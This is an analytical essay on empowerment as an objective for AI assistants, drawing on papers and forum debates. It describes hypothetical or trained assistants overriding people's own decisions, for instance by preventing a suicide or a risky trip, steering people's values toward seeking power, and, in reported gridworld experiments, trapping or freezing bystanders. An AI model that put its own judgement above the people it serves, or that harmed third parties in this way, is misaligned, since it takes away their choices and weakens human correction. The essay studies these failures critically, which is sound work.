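Suppose a woman has one friend who drives her wherever she asks and another who refuses when he thinks the trip is a bad idea, which is about half the time. If the state description doesn't capture his reasons, his judgement counts as noise, and the second friend scores 0.32 bits, the same as the musician's partner who forgets to come. The first friend adds to her score, so in this example it is fairer to complain that empowerment favours ties to people who do as they are told than that it favours people without ties.

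### Trust, couples and children

The companion in the dungeon game sometimes fled from the player. Its calculation treated all of the player's available actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so it kept out of range. Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected this by excluding from the calculation any player action that was likely enough to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. They argue that some such assumption about the player is strictly necessary for supportive behaviour, and that learning how a particular player behaves would further improve the companion's support.

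An assistant that advised a married couple about money could make the same mistake. Suppose a wife's own savings give her eight options, or 3 bits, and a joint account would give her sixteen, or 4 bits, unless her husband emptied it and left her with one option, or 0 bits. If emptying the account is one of four things he could do and the assistant treats them as equally likely, she can expect 3 bits from it, no better than keeping her money separate. If the assistant has learned that the chance of his emptying it is one in a hundred, she can expect 3.96 bits, and sharing looks better.

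It also matters whether the assistant serves one person or the couple. Joint empowerment is never lower than either partner's own empowerment. In the duet example, each musician has 0.32 bits if the other turns up half the time, but together they have 1 bit because they can jointly decide whether the duet happens. An assistant working for the pair would count no loss from a tie that an assistant working for one of them would score at 0.32 bits. But the joint figure doesn't show which partner decides, and would be the same if one always gave way.

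Children are the hardest case for Cannell. He accepts that an AI empowering a fixed group of people might try to end reproduction, because it uses a large share of their resources. He expects this tendency to weaken when the AI's concern extends to humanity in general. If empowerment is measured only by where the parents can go, a couple who could reach eight towns before having children and can reach two afterwards drops from 3 bits to 1.

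Including the child in the description could reverse this. If the parents can determine which of eight languages or instruments she learns, that adds 3 bits, which more than makes up for the lost towns. But the gain comes from treating the child as something her parents control. Their score would fall again as she grew up and began to decide for herself, even though most parents are trying to help her do that.

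### Which parts of the charge hold

The objection that empowerment penalises spending money is strongest against channel capacity. It applies whenever the horizon is long enough for a second purchase to matter, and it gets stronger as the horizon lengthens. Individual power reduces the penalty but does not remove it at ordinary discount rates. Effective empowerment largely avoids the objection, though it favours purchases that have lasting effects.

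Mobile people score higher on capacity when the horizon is short and the description consists mainly of places. This advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens if people who travel slowly can still get everywhere eventually. On effective empowerment, someone who moves about scores higher than someone who could but doesn't, at any horizon. None of the measures favours solitude in itself, but depending on people who may not turn up lowers a person's capacity and individual power, and a commitment that a person always keeps adds nothing to their effective empowerment.

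Designers can't easily fix all three problems by adjusting the settings, because a change that helps with one often makes another worse. Lengthening the horizon reduces the advantage of owning a car but increases the advantage of owning capital. Switching from capacity to effective empowerment removes the reason to hoard but wipes out the carer's score. A finer state description allows her afternoons with her father to count, but it can also let every extra coin a rich person has count in full.

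Some comparisons give the same result under every setting. For example, a person with no money, no way to leave town and nobody to rely on scores low on all three measures, and most people would agree that she needs help. The measures are much less reliable for the carer, who would score just as low on one of them even though she has what she wants.

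## When a person chooses to give up options

A low empowerment score harms people only if an assistant acts on it, and the clearest conflicts arise when a person lowers her own score on purpose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* says that perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment is that it may work against a person's goal when pursuing that goal limits her capacity to pursue others. For example, a family that has a child can no longer travel as freely. The paper proposes no change to the objective that would prevent this conflict.

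Stephen Zhao raised the same problem in a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, and gave it as one reason he had decided against a research project on human empowerment. He argued that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and its consequences even if they lose power by doing so. His examples were environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree in protest, tourists who go deep into the ocean in a submarine, and people who wish to die, an example from an earlier comment by JenniferRM.

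### Tied to a tree

Suppose the protester could normally go to any of eight places each day, which gives him 3 bits of empowerment. While the rope holds, he has 0 bits. If he stays for ten days, an assistant that adds up his daily empowerment counts a loss of 30 bits. Saving the wood offsets this loss only if it gives him something to do later. If he can walk in the wood afterwards, it counts as a ninth place and adds 0.17 bits a day. Without discounting, the wood would have to stand for about six months to make up for the ten days. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per day, it would never make up for them. If the state description records only where he is, a wood he could never reach again would add nothing.

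A description that also records whether the wood is standing helps less than one might expect. Before he ties himself up, saving the wood is one more outcome he could bring about, and his score includes it. Once he has acted, that ability is gone and his score falls to zero. The assistant would prefer him to keep the ability to protest for as long as possible without using it, much as it would prefer him to keep a coin. (A measure based on goals, like the one in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, can still give him credit for a goal he has attained.)

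Empowerment also gives the same score to a protester who ties himself in place to block loggers and a hostage tied up by a captor. Neither can leave, and the calculation doesn't depend on who tied the rope or why, so an assistant maximizing empowerment would have the same reason to free both. It might instead leave a knife within the protester's reach, which would restore 1 bit of empowerment by letting him choose between staying and going. But if the protest works because the loggers know he can't leave, giving him the knife would make it ineffective.

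Zhao considered a repair in which the assistant has two modes, one that empowers people and one that infers their goals and helps with them. A higher-level module would switch between the two when it detected that a person meant to commit himself. Zhao expected this to cause new problems. One is that it brings back goal inference just when a wrong guess would do the most harm, because the module has to judge from the person's behaviour whether he really means to do something he can't undo.

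Giving up an option doesn't always lower the score. Cannell points out that someone who arranges in advance to be unable to buy an addictive drug may gain empowerment, since addiction would take away more options than the arrangement does. The reader who proposed the encrypting box listed other reasons for wanting less power. A person might want others to have it, expect it to corrupt her, or prefer to be unable to destroy the sun with a typing error. Cannell's reply applies to the last of these, because losing the sun would take away most of her options. It doesn't apply to the other two, where she would have less power and be content with that.

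### A few hours in a submarine

The submarine passenger gives up nearly all her options for a few hours and accepts some risk of dying. Cannell answers that the passenger exchanges money for knowledge and a good story, but this covers only the price of the ticket, not the lost options or the risk of death.

The lost hours hardly matter to an assistant that looks years ahead, but the risk does. Suppose she has 3 bits of empowerment every month and γ is 0.99 per month. Her discounted future empowerment then totals 300 bits, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it lowers the expected total by 0.3 bits, which a useful story could easily make up for. If γ is 0.999, the total is 3,000 bits and the same risk lowers it by 3. The value of a story that stops being useful after a year barely changes with the higher γ. The further ahead the assistant looks, the more it will discourage her from going.

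Cannell expects people's own planning horizons to lengthen too, because he thinks they may eventually stop dying of old age. Someone who expected to live ten thousand years might well share the assistant's caution. She might also want to take some risks in a life that long, such as a submarine trip, but nothing in the objective would leave that decision to her.

### The wish to die

JenniferRM imagined living for 500 years, climbing mountains and proving theorems, and then deciding that this world was not for her and wanting to end her life. She asked how an empowering AI would react. Cannell replied that an AI working solely for her empowerment would never favor her giving up, though its opposition might no longer matter if it had already made her powerful enough. He added that an AI serving all of humanity might accept some suicides because they would hardly lower total empowerment. Letting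 her die because she makes so little difference to the total is a poor substitute for respecting her decision.

Once a person dies, she can't influence anything, so her score stays at zero. Pain lowers the score only if it limits what she can do. Cannell concedes in another discussion that an empowering AI would want to keep people alive and wealthy but might care less about their suffering than one would like.

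Suppose a patient who could live for many more years has eight outcomes open to her each month, and the law then gives her the right to an assisted death. This adds a ninth outcome and raises her score from 3 bits to 3.17. But with a discount factor γ of 0.99 per month, the assistant would do better to take the right away if her chance of using it in any month were above about one in 1,750, so it would support the right only for people who were almost certain not to use it.

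Cannell doesn't regard this as a fault. He told Zhao he was somewhat confident that any fully successful alignment method would prevent suicide, and he called empowerment's agreement on this point a "key litmus test". His standard was coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

In Cannell's main example, a cosmic ray gives Bob, a happy man, a benign brain tumour that makes him suicidal. Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and even after the accident he would probably accept a cure. Cannell also imagines all the possible versions of Bob, and argues that those who want to die and those who want to live could agree on a future with more happy Bobs and fewer suicidal ones. He also argues that most people would prefer others not to die by suicide, and that even weak preferences like this would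 prevail once an AI had combined everybody's.

The tumour example is persuasive for cases like Bob's, where the wish to die has an outside cause and a cure, and the person would be glad of the cure. It is much less persuasive for a patient with an incurable illness who has been asking to die for two years. Cannell has in mind an AI that could relieve almost any suffering. Far fewer people would face this decision if such an AI existed, but an assistant limited to present medicine can't offer that relief. The agreement among possible Bobs concerns which of them should come to exist, and it doesn't settle how to treat one who already does. The appeal to other people's preferences lets strangers override the patient's own preference about her death.

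Another reader pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries and thought it was right in some situations. Such laws leave the decision to the patient, but only when she meets certain conditions. An assistant that maximized her empowerment would oppose her decision even if she met all of them.

Zhao thought this case best illustrated how empowerment can conflict with what people want, and described someone who wants to die, cannot, and feels steadily worse as a nightmare. A further reply to Cannell argued that if a person has to overpower an AI or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want, its designers still need corrigibility, meaning that the AI accepts correction. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* holds that corrigibility has no use if empowerment is a sufficient objective, so needing it would count as a failure. The problem would also arise over much smaller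 matters, because the AI would oppose any reduction in her power. Cannell answered that nobody would need to negotiate with an AI that wants to give people more options, but the critics were asking about someone who wants fewer.

Cannell also accepts that empowerment and people's values do not converge for someone who wants to die. His case for preventing her death therefore depends on his separate claims about what she, and everyone else, would want on reflection, and those claims put the assistant's judgement about her above her own.

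### Turning people into seekers of power

An assistant that can't stop people from giving up options for something they care about could try to make them care less about it. Steiner's image of rivers running into one ocean describes this danger. On his account, a kind person, a sadist and a machine that wants only to make paperclips would all end up wanting the same thing.

Cannell thinks the image is backwards, because the future branches. People may need similar means, but each person's route depends on where she starts and what is in her way. He adds that all organisms evolved under pressure to reproduce, yet they did not become alike. He also denies that an AI has any incentive to alter people's long-term goals, and argues that an AI that truly empowered a person would give her power over itself too. He notes that the assistants Franzmeyer and colleagues trained did not try to erase their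 leader's goals. However, those assistants had no means of doing so.

The claim about incentives holds when two goals leave a person with equally many options along the way, so an assistant would gain nothing by turning a botanist into a geologist. It would gain by turning a protester into someone who doesn't care about woods, because each ten-day protest means 30 fewer bits of empowerment. Steiner's extreme case is the person who wants to die. The AI would serve its objective either by convincing her that life is worth living or by preventing her from affecting the world. Steiner therefore only needs to show that the AI would stop some goals from having any effect, whether or not it changes them.

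Cannell rejects the comparison with a paperclip machine, but he partly accepts the milder charge that an AI built to maximize human empowerment would tend to erase the practical differences between a person and the "maximally longtermist version" of her. Without something to preserve her identity, he says, the AI would favor her constantly sacrificing for the long term.

### Identity as a constraint

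Cannell expects that calculating a person's empowerment will itself protect her identity. To do the calculation for a possible future, an AI first has to identify her in it. If it had changed her beyond recognition, it couldn't count the resulting person's power as hers.

Steiner calls this a reasonable way to build the AI but replies that identity then only constrains the search. The AI looks for the most powerful future being that still counts as her by whatever standard it uses. It has no reason to preserve anything the standard leaves out or to change her less than the standard allows.

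Suppose the AI rates how similar each future version of a woman is to her present self, from 0 to 1, and accepts any version rated above 0.9. Making her indifferent to music lowers the rating by 0.04 and frees several evenings a week. Making her less attached to her father lowers it by 0.05 and frees her to move to another town. The AI would make both changes, since her rating would still be 0.91. If it compared her each year only with the year before, it could make changes of that size every year. Always comparing her with who she is now would prevent this, but it might also rule out the ordinary changes people go through between twenty and sixty.

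Cannell expects people to lose some of their values but "clearly not all or even the majority". He concedes that an AI might want to change people's discount rates, and he describes sex as the main value that departs from empowerment, since organisms that wanted only power would never mate. He finds it plausible that an empowering AI would want people to upload their minds into computers and would want fewer people with biological bodies. He sees this as continuing a trend already under way in richer and better educated societies. He is less worried about sex than about reproduction, because sex uses few resources and might survive as a form of fun.

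He also argues that uploaded minds would compete for resources, so they would face the same pressure to gain power whatever the AI did. He may be right about the competition, but this is a weak defence of the objective, because people often want an assistant to help them resist such pressure.

Another reader objected that people want fun, and want to avoid suffering, as ends in themselves. Cannell mostly agreed about where these wants come from. In his view, evolution gave people a direct liking for fun because having fun tended to make them more capable, so they don't have to reason that fun leads to power before they want it. He expects an empowering AI to preserve or improve fun because so much of it is useful. But if people like fun directly, they will also like some fun that brings no power, and the AI would have no reason to protect that part.

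### The child and the stair fence

These calculations all depend on predictions, and the person and the assistant may predict different things. The issue came up when another reader observed that people accept many restrictions for safety, such as fences at the top of stairs, limits on the sale of some drugs and sockets that cover live wires. Cannell replied that these can increase empowerment in the long run, because death and disability destroy so much of it.

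The reader answered that this reasoning needs a model of human irrationality. Perfectly rational people wouldn't make simple, avoidable mistakes, so a fence would only take an option away from them. The reader thought that building such a model involves most of the difficulty of aligning an AI. Cannell said that the AI doesn't need such a model and that using one would generally be a mistake. His example was a child who doesn't understand what the fence is for. If the AI relied on her understanding of the world to judge her options, it would get them wrong, so it should use its own more accurate understanding and put up the fence.

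Suppose the child can reach four rooms upstairs, and the stairs lead down to a fifth. The fence reduces her empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2. Knowing more about the stairs doesn't change this if she could go down them safely. The fence scores higher than open stairs only if the AI also predicts that she will sometimes fall. If the chance of a fatal fall is one in a hundred each month and her future empowerment totals about 200 bits, open stairs lose her 2 bits a month on average and add only 0.32.

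An AI can treat a small child's fall as random noise between her action and its result, because she can't fully control her feet. But an adult who signs a ruinous loan does so deliberately, and to predict that she will sign it, the AI needs a model of how she misjudges loans. The reader's objection therefore still applies to most of the choices an assistant might try to protect adults from.

Cannell's answer is also hard to reconcile with what he says about cryptocurrency, where people's own knowledge limits which outcomes count, rather than the AI's knowledge as in the fence case. An assistant could use both, relying on a person's beliefs to work out which plans she might form and on its own to predict their consequences. But wherever their beliefs differ, it would be predicting that she will make a mistake, and it would need the model of human error that Cannell hoped to do without.

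The fence is an easy case because the child will grow up and agree that it was needed. The protester may believe that ten days on the rope will save the wood, while the assistant correctly predicts that the loggers will return in spring. If it tells him, he may go home, or he may stay because he doesn't want anyone to cut the trees down without meeting resistance. In that case, a better forecast has no bearing on his choice. The assistant could learn this by asking him, but an objective that counts only his options would give it no reason to act on his answer.

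## Whose power counts when several people are affected

The protester who ties himself to a tree gives up his own options, but he also takes some away from the loggers. An assistant limits the loggers' options if it helps him stay there and restores them if it cuts him loose, but it ignores both effects if it measures only the protester's empowerment.

Any empowerment formula needs somebody's actions as an input, so designers have to decide whose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes a single human, and notes that this is equivalent to maximizing the joint empowerment of everyone the assistant doesn't control. It adds that designers could easily adapt the method to serve one chosen individual, and urges them to choose carefully because power has historically been unequally distributed. They could also flip the sign of the objective so that the "assistant" minimizes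 someone's empowerment, and the paper gives handicapping political opponents as an example.

The paper offers no rule for choosing whose power counts. A robot on a hospital ward could serve the patient, the nurses or everyone who enters. Choosing among them means judging whose power matters, and designers make that judgement even if they never write it down.

### A robot that blocks the corridor

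Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, tested how an assistant that serves one person affects a bystander. In a conference abstract from the same year, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, they explain that their interest came from caregiving. A carer often wants to improve someone's autonomy in general, which makes empowerment an attractive objective, but homes also contain relatives and other carers.

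They consider a bystander disempowered by an assistant if her total empowerment over time is lower with that assistant than with a reference assistant, such as one that does nothing.

Their theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's future empowerment and lower the bystander's. Suppose a robot blocks a corridor five times, an idle robot would never block it, and each blocking lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.4 bits. She loses at least 2 bits this way. If everything else the robot does differently from an idle one gives her back at most 0.5 bits, she ends up at least 1.5 bits worse off. This follows almost directly from the theorem's assumptions, which include the limit on what she gets back. But the conclusion does not depend on the size of the user's gain, and an assistant that gives the bystander no weight will take 3 bits from her to gain the user 0.01 bits.

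Experiments can test how often a trained assistant would choose such actions. Yang and colleagues put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and bystander are programs that take the shortest route to their goals. Each earns a reward for arriving, and neither reward depends on the other's, so the set-up doesn't make them rivals. The assistant learns by trial and error to raise the user's empowerment without knowing either person's goal.

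The tests use a rough empowerment score. The program tries each of a person's possible first actions many times, moves everybody at random afterwards and records where she ends up. The score is the information, in bits, that her first action carries about her later position when she is equally likely to take any action. It therefore measures neither true empowerment nor effective empowerment. The tests also recorded whether people reached their goals, and bystanders lost reward as well as bits, so the harm was not just an artifact of the score.

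In one hand-built layout, the assistant shut the bystander in a hallway by pushing a box, and never pulled the box back though it could have. Yang and colleagues point out that stepping aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them gave the user less help and did the bystander about as much harm. The same was true of an assistant with no body, which could move any box on the grid and couldn't block anyone itself.

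In a fourth layout, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps at a time. Rewarded only for the user's empowerment, it learned to do this and did so more often as training went on. The user had more empowerment when the assistant froze the bystander more often, probably because a person who stands still interferes less with where the user ends up.

### Goal inference did no better

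Yang and colleagues first presented these results as a warning about goal-agnostic objectives. They later revised and retitled the paper, extending the warning to any assistant that works for one user's benefit. The broader warning fits the revised results, which include a comparison with goal inference.

The comparison used 100 random layouts at each of four levels of assistant ability. Assistants trained on empowerment disempowered the bystander in 43%, 56%, 31% and 27% of the layouts, compared with 49%, 61%, 58% and 96% for assistants that inferred the user's goal. Empowerment therefore did no worse than its main rival at any level. The first two differences are small enough that they might be due to chance, but the last two are not.

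Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment depends strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities, not only on the layout. Their theorem suggests a possible reason, since bystanders' losses depend on how often the assistant makes trade-offs and how much it incidentally gives back to them. To raise a user's empowerment, an assistant has to keep much of the grid open to her, and the bystander can use the same squares. An assistant that has settled on one destination for the user loses nothing by filling the rest of the grid with boxes. That would explain the wide gaps, though the percentages alone can't confirm it.

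The percentages also don't estimate how often this would happen in a home. The program that generated the layouts looked for a spot where the user could be boxed in, put boxes around her, and kept the other boxes off the bystander's route. Every layout began with the user confined and the bystander free to move, so the bystander had a lot of power to lose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time.

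If a trapped user gains 2 bits and a bystander who could go anywhere loses half a bit, the definition counts the bystander as disempowered, although many people would think the exchange fair. Drivers lose an option in the same sense when a council turns a parking space into a wheelchair ramp. Because the definition compares the bystander's power with what she would otherwise have had, it treats any existing advantage as hers to keep. The warning about historical inequities suggests that it sometimes shouldn't. The blocked hallway is an easier case, because stepping aside would have helped the user just as much without reducing the bystander's power.

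The simulated people couldn't shout at the robot, ask it to move the box or agree to take turns in the hallway. Real people would do all of these, which might prevent much of the harm or might give the hallway to whoever complains loudest. The grids also cover only movement, so they provide no evidence about an assistant that gets its user the last appointment at a clinic or outbids a neighbour for a flat, where one person's gain is another's loss.

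### Adding the bystander's score

The obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the bystander's power too. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the two people's empowerment, which they call joint empowerment. They tested it on 110 versions of a single map with a hallway, changing only the positions of the goals and a key that each person had to pick up first. An assistant trained on the user's empowerment alone had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. This share is much higher than in the random layouts because every version had the same hallway. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box across it.

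In those 106 versions, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no statistically significant effect in the rest. Yang and colleagues had not expected the joint objective to work so well. However, the bystander's reward rose and the user's fell significantly, compared with an assistant that served the user alone. In one layout they examined in detail, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

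The fall in the user's reward could be a failure or a success. Someone who bought the robot to help her out of a corner has a worse robot. A neighbour who can now leave the hallway might reply that the original robot helped her so much only because it left him worse off. Yang and colleagues say that the joint assistant may be better aligned with wider social values, but they leave open whose interests it should serve.

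They credit the idea of joint empowerment to van der Heiden and colleagues, but that version pools everyone's actions into one score instead of adding up individual scores. Suppose two people each have a switch for the same staircase light, and flipping either one changes whether it is on. If each of them flips at random, knowing one person's choice doesn't help predict whether the light is on, so their individual scores add up to 0 bits. Their pooled score is 1 bit, because together they fully control the light. An assistant maximizing the sum would therefore have a reason to change this setup, while one maximizing the pooled score would not.

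### Equal weights

A plain sum gives every person's bits the same weight. This can change what an assistant does, even though it seems neutral, as the following example with invented numbers shows. An elderly man owns a robot and lives with his daughter. His bedroom is full of boxes, and the robot has time to do one of three things with them.

| What the robot does | Father (bits) | Daughter (bits) | Sum | Sum with father counted twice | Lower of the two |
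|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the boxes where they are | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stacks them all in the hallway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Carries a few to the spare room | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Puts some in the hallway and some in the spare room | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

A robot that serves only the father fills the hallway with boxes. A robot that gives father and daughter equal weight puts the boxes in the spare room, and so does one that may help him only in ways that don't reduce his daughter's power. If the robot counts the father's power twice, because he owns the robot or needs it more, it fills the hallway. A robot that prioritises whoever has less power divides the boxes. The definition of empowerment doesn't favour any of these rules over the others.

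Counting in bits adds a further judgement. Each bit is a doubling, so when a sum weighs people equally, taking the daughter from two places to one cancels out against taking her father from eight to sixteen. She would have no choice left, and he would have eight more places than he probably wanted. (The measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* rules this exchange out, by combining people's scores so that no gain to someone who already has a choice makes up for taking another person's last one.)

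Equal weights can also direct help away from the people who have the least power. Suppose a healthy woman and a chronically ill one are each locked in a hall with four doors, and the robot can unlock only one hall. The healthy woman would gain 2 bits, while the ill woman, whose attempts to leave fail half the time, would gain 1. A robot that maximizes the sum would unlock the healthy woman's hall, and would do so again if it faced the same choice the next day. Designers who wanted to correct an existing inequality would have to weight the ill woman's bits more than twice as heavily as the healthy woman's, which means deciding in advance who has too little power.

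The number of people also matters. On a ward with one patient and ten other people, a change that gives the patient 3 bits of empowerment and takes 0.4 bits from each of the others lowers the total by 1 bit, so the patient's own robot would not make it. The robot would also need information about what each of those ten people could do, which Yang and colleagues consider potentially unrealistic with many bystanders. An assistant might therefore leave out the people it has the least information about, such as visitors, even though nobody had decided that they shouldn't count.

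Some people are bystanders because they have no assistant, or a worse one. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) divides the inequality that AI agents could create into differences in who has them, how good they are and how many each person has. It argues that agents differ from earlier technologies because they act on a person's behalf and compete directly with one another, though under the right conditions they could also make people more equal. Yang and colleagues tested only one assistant at a time. If the father and the daughter each had a robot that served nobody else, the robots might keep carrying the same boxes in and out of the hallway, and the owner of the faster robot would get to use the hallway.

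## A measure built on attainable goals, with its value choices stated

An assistant that serves both the father and his daughter needs a rule for combining their scores, and channel capacity doesn't supply one. Heitzig and Potham derive such a rule, along with a new measure of each person's power. They posted a first version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, in July 2025 and reworked it in 2026. An assistant of their design calculates how well people could attain each goal on a long list, whether or not they actually have that goal. Heitzig and Potham state their value judgements openly, as axioms (conditions the measure must meet) and as numbers that designers can change.

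### Why they reject channel capacity

Heitzig and Potham's main objection is that channel capacity has no clear meaning in terms of attaining goals. To reach capacity, a person would have to spread her actions across many outcomes, but people who want a particular outcome act to bring it about. Capacity also doesn't reflect what she knows or how often she makes mistakes.

In the hall with four unlabelled buttons, capacity is 2 bits whether or not the person knows which button opens which room. On the attainable-goals measure, she scores 0.32 bits if she has to guess and 2.32 if the buttons are labelled, so an assistant can raise her score by labelling them.

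Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related point about information. Suppose that nine times in ten, a machine makes the drink a person selects, and otherwise it breaks down. Somebody then swaps the wiring for tea and coffee, and she keeps pressing the buttons as before. If she is equally likely to want either drink, an observer who sees the result learns 0.9 bits about what she wanted, both before and after the swap. A measure of attainment would change, because she gets the drink she wants 90% of the time before the swap and never after it.

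### From single goals to individual power

In this framework, a goal is a set of states in which the person has what she wants. The first axiom, coverage, requires every state to belong to at least one goal. She has therefore always attained at least one goal, and her power can't fall below zero.

Her capability for a goal g in state s is

C(s, g) = 1 if she has already attained g, and otherwise γₕ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′

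A person's capability for a goal is zero if she can't attain it. Otherwise it is roughly the chance that she would attain it, reduced for delay by the discount factor γₕ. The assistant computes capability from a model of how she would act if she had that goal. Several formulas satisfy the axioms for capability, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

Individual power combines the capabilities:

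I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals

Different axioms force different parts of this formula:

- Neutrality requires the score to ignore which goal is which. Together with an independence axiom, under which a goal she could attain equally well in two situations doesn't affect their ranking, it leads to a sum in which every goal counts alike.
- The score can't change when designers add a goal she has no chance of attaining, so such goals contribute zero.
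- An equal delay to every goal must not change which of two situations scores higher. This forces each capability to enter as a power, C^ζ.
- Preference for reliability makes ζ greater than 1. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one has to raise the score.
- If her life consists of two unconnected parts, her power in the whole must be the sum of her power in each. This produces the logarithm.

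The last step of the proof has a small gap because it assumes that her capability for two unconnected goals together is the product of her capabilities for each. If each goal is one step away and γₕ is 0.9, the product is 0.81, but she could attain both in the same step, so her capability for both is 0.9. The difference disappears as γₕ approaches 1.

Being neutral between goals is itself a value judgement, because it gives staying alive the same weight as standing on a particular paving stone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the sum has the same form as a calculation with a uniform prior over goals. Favouring reliability is also a value judgement. With ζ at 2, a woman with a one-in-ten chance at each of ten ambitions gets 0.1 from them in the sum, while a woman certain of a single ambition gets 1. An assistant maximising the sum would therefore steer the first woman towards one safe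 career. Some people would welcome that, but actors and founders of small companies have usually chosen otherwise.

Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 as a natural value for ζ because it makes the scores for full control and pure chance symmetric. With four possible outcomes, full control scores 2 bits and pure chance scores −2. But this calculation leaves out the person's starting state. Coverage includes that state, which changes the scores to 2.32 and 0.32, so they are no longer symmetric.

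### Several people

To combine people's scores, the assistant computes

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I), summed over all people

Each person adds a penalty that is 1 when she has 0 bits of power and shrinks towards 0 as her power grows. An anonymity axiom makes everyone's penalty follow the same formula, and another axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the total unchanged. The total must also rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. This aversion to inequality makes ξ positive.

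With ξ at 1, the father's robot divides his boxes between the hallway and the spare room, leaving him and his daughter with 2 bits each. With ξ at 0.1, it puts a few in the spare room, leaving him with 1 bit and her with 4, the same result as maximizing a plain sum. The axioms require the rule to be averse to inequality, but they allow both values of ξ and so don't determine how averse it should be.

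A higher ξ gives more protection to a person's last bit of choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to 2^ξ − 1 others who have 1 bit each can make up for it. That is one other person when ξ is 1, and seven when ξ is 3. With eight others and ξ still at 3, however, raising each of them from two options to five is enough to justify taking away the first person's last choice.

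Aversion to inequality doesn't help the chronically ill woman in the locked hall. She and the healthy woman both start at 0 bits. On this measure, unlocking her hall adds 1 bit and unlocking the healthy woman's adds 2.32 bits, so the robot still opens the healthy woman's door first.

### Later years and uncertain ones

The assistant also has to weigh power now against power later, and a safe future against a risky one. It uses

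L(s) = −log₂ E[ (Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ ]

where Pₜ is the combined power t steps from now and E is the average over possible futures. The axioms for these two steps permit three forms each, including a plain average. Heitzig and Potham pick the forms that penalize uneven power over time and uncertainty, because they want the assistant to reduce both.

Suppose there is one person and ξ, η and ρ are all 1. In the earlier gamble, an assistant that maximized expected empowerment passed up ten certain options for an equal chance of 300 options or just one. Under this measure, the certain offer scores 3.32 bits and the gamble scores just under 1 bit.

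This caution counts heavily against people who bind themselves. The protester's penalty is 1 on a day when he has 0 bits and 1/8 on an ordinary day with 3 bits, so a day of protest counts as much as eight ordinary days. If the wood he saves gives him a ninth place to go, it has to stand for about 21 months to make up for ten days of protest, compared with six months under a plain sum of bits.

| Number | What it controls | Permitted values | Value in the 2025 simulation |
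|---|---|---|---|
| γₕ | How much delay lowers capability | Between 0 and 1 (axioms) | 0.99 |
| ζ | Preference for reliable outcomes | Above 1 (axioms) | 2 |
| ξ | Aversion to inequality between people | Above 0 (axioms) | 1 |
| γᵣ | Weight of later power | Between 0 and 1 (axioms) | 0.99 |
| η | Aversion to uneven power over time | Above 0 (designers' choice) | 1.1 |
| ρ | Aversion to uncertainty | Above 0 (designers' choice) | 1 (implied) |
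| βᵣ | How strictly the assistant picks the best action | Above 0 (designers' choice) | 5 |

The last number, βᵣ, makes the assistant favor higher-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. With βᵣ at 5, it is 32 times as likely to take an action as an alternative that scores 1 bit lower. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, and an assistant that pushed the score as high as possible might damage those aspects.

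### Menus, confirmations and promises

Heitzig and Potham prove several predictions about behaviour in toy models with one person and a handful of states. In one of them, the assistant decides how many options to offer. The person picks the option she wants with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where k is the number of options and β measures how reliably she chooses. The best menu has about

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

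options, which is 19 when β is 3 and ζ is 2. She then scores 2.40 bits, compared with 1.60 for a menu of four and 1.51 for a menu of a hundred. An assistant maximizing capacity would keep adding options for ever.

The result is less reassuring than it looks, because with 19 options she picks the one she wants only 53% of the time, compared with 87% with four. When ζ = 2, she picks correctly from the highest-scoring menu about half the time for any large β, because each extra goal raises the score until her mistakes cancel the gain. Designers who found this unhelpful could raise ζ to 3, where the highest-scoring menu has nine or ten options and she picks correctly about 70% of the time.

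Another model explains when the assistant would ask for confirmation. A person wants the robot to do A or B but gives the wrong order some of the time. If she fails to repeat the same order at every confirmation, the process starts again. Her capability, when she must give the order k times in all, is

γₕᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γₕᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

where ε is her error rate. With errors 10% of the time and γₕ at 0.99, the value is 0.891 for one order, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three. The robot therefore asks for one confirmation and then obeys. (*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* had put it at two confirmations.) At an error rate of 1% it obeys at once, and at 40% it wants three orders. At 49% it obeys at once again, since she is then almost as likely to spoil a correct order by failing to confirm it.

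A third proof supports the earlier point about promises. If the person is perfectly rational, a robot that always takes the best action does at least as well by committing in advance to the behaviour it would have chosen anyway. Real robots couldn't explain their whole behaviour, so Heitzig and Potham consider one with a few buttons to label. It sorts the person's possible goals into groups and gives each group a button. If there are two buttons, and ten goals involve going outdoors, nine involve cooking and one involves the cello, someone who wants to play the cello will probably have no button for it. People with unusual goals can therefore still get the worst service, even though every goal has equal weight in the sum.

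### Buttons the robot disables

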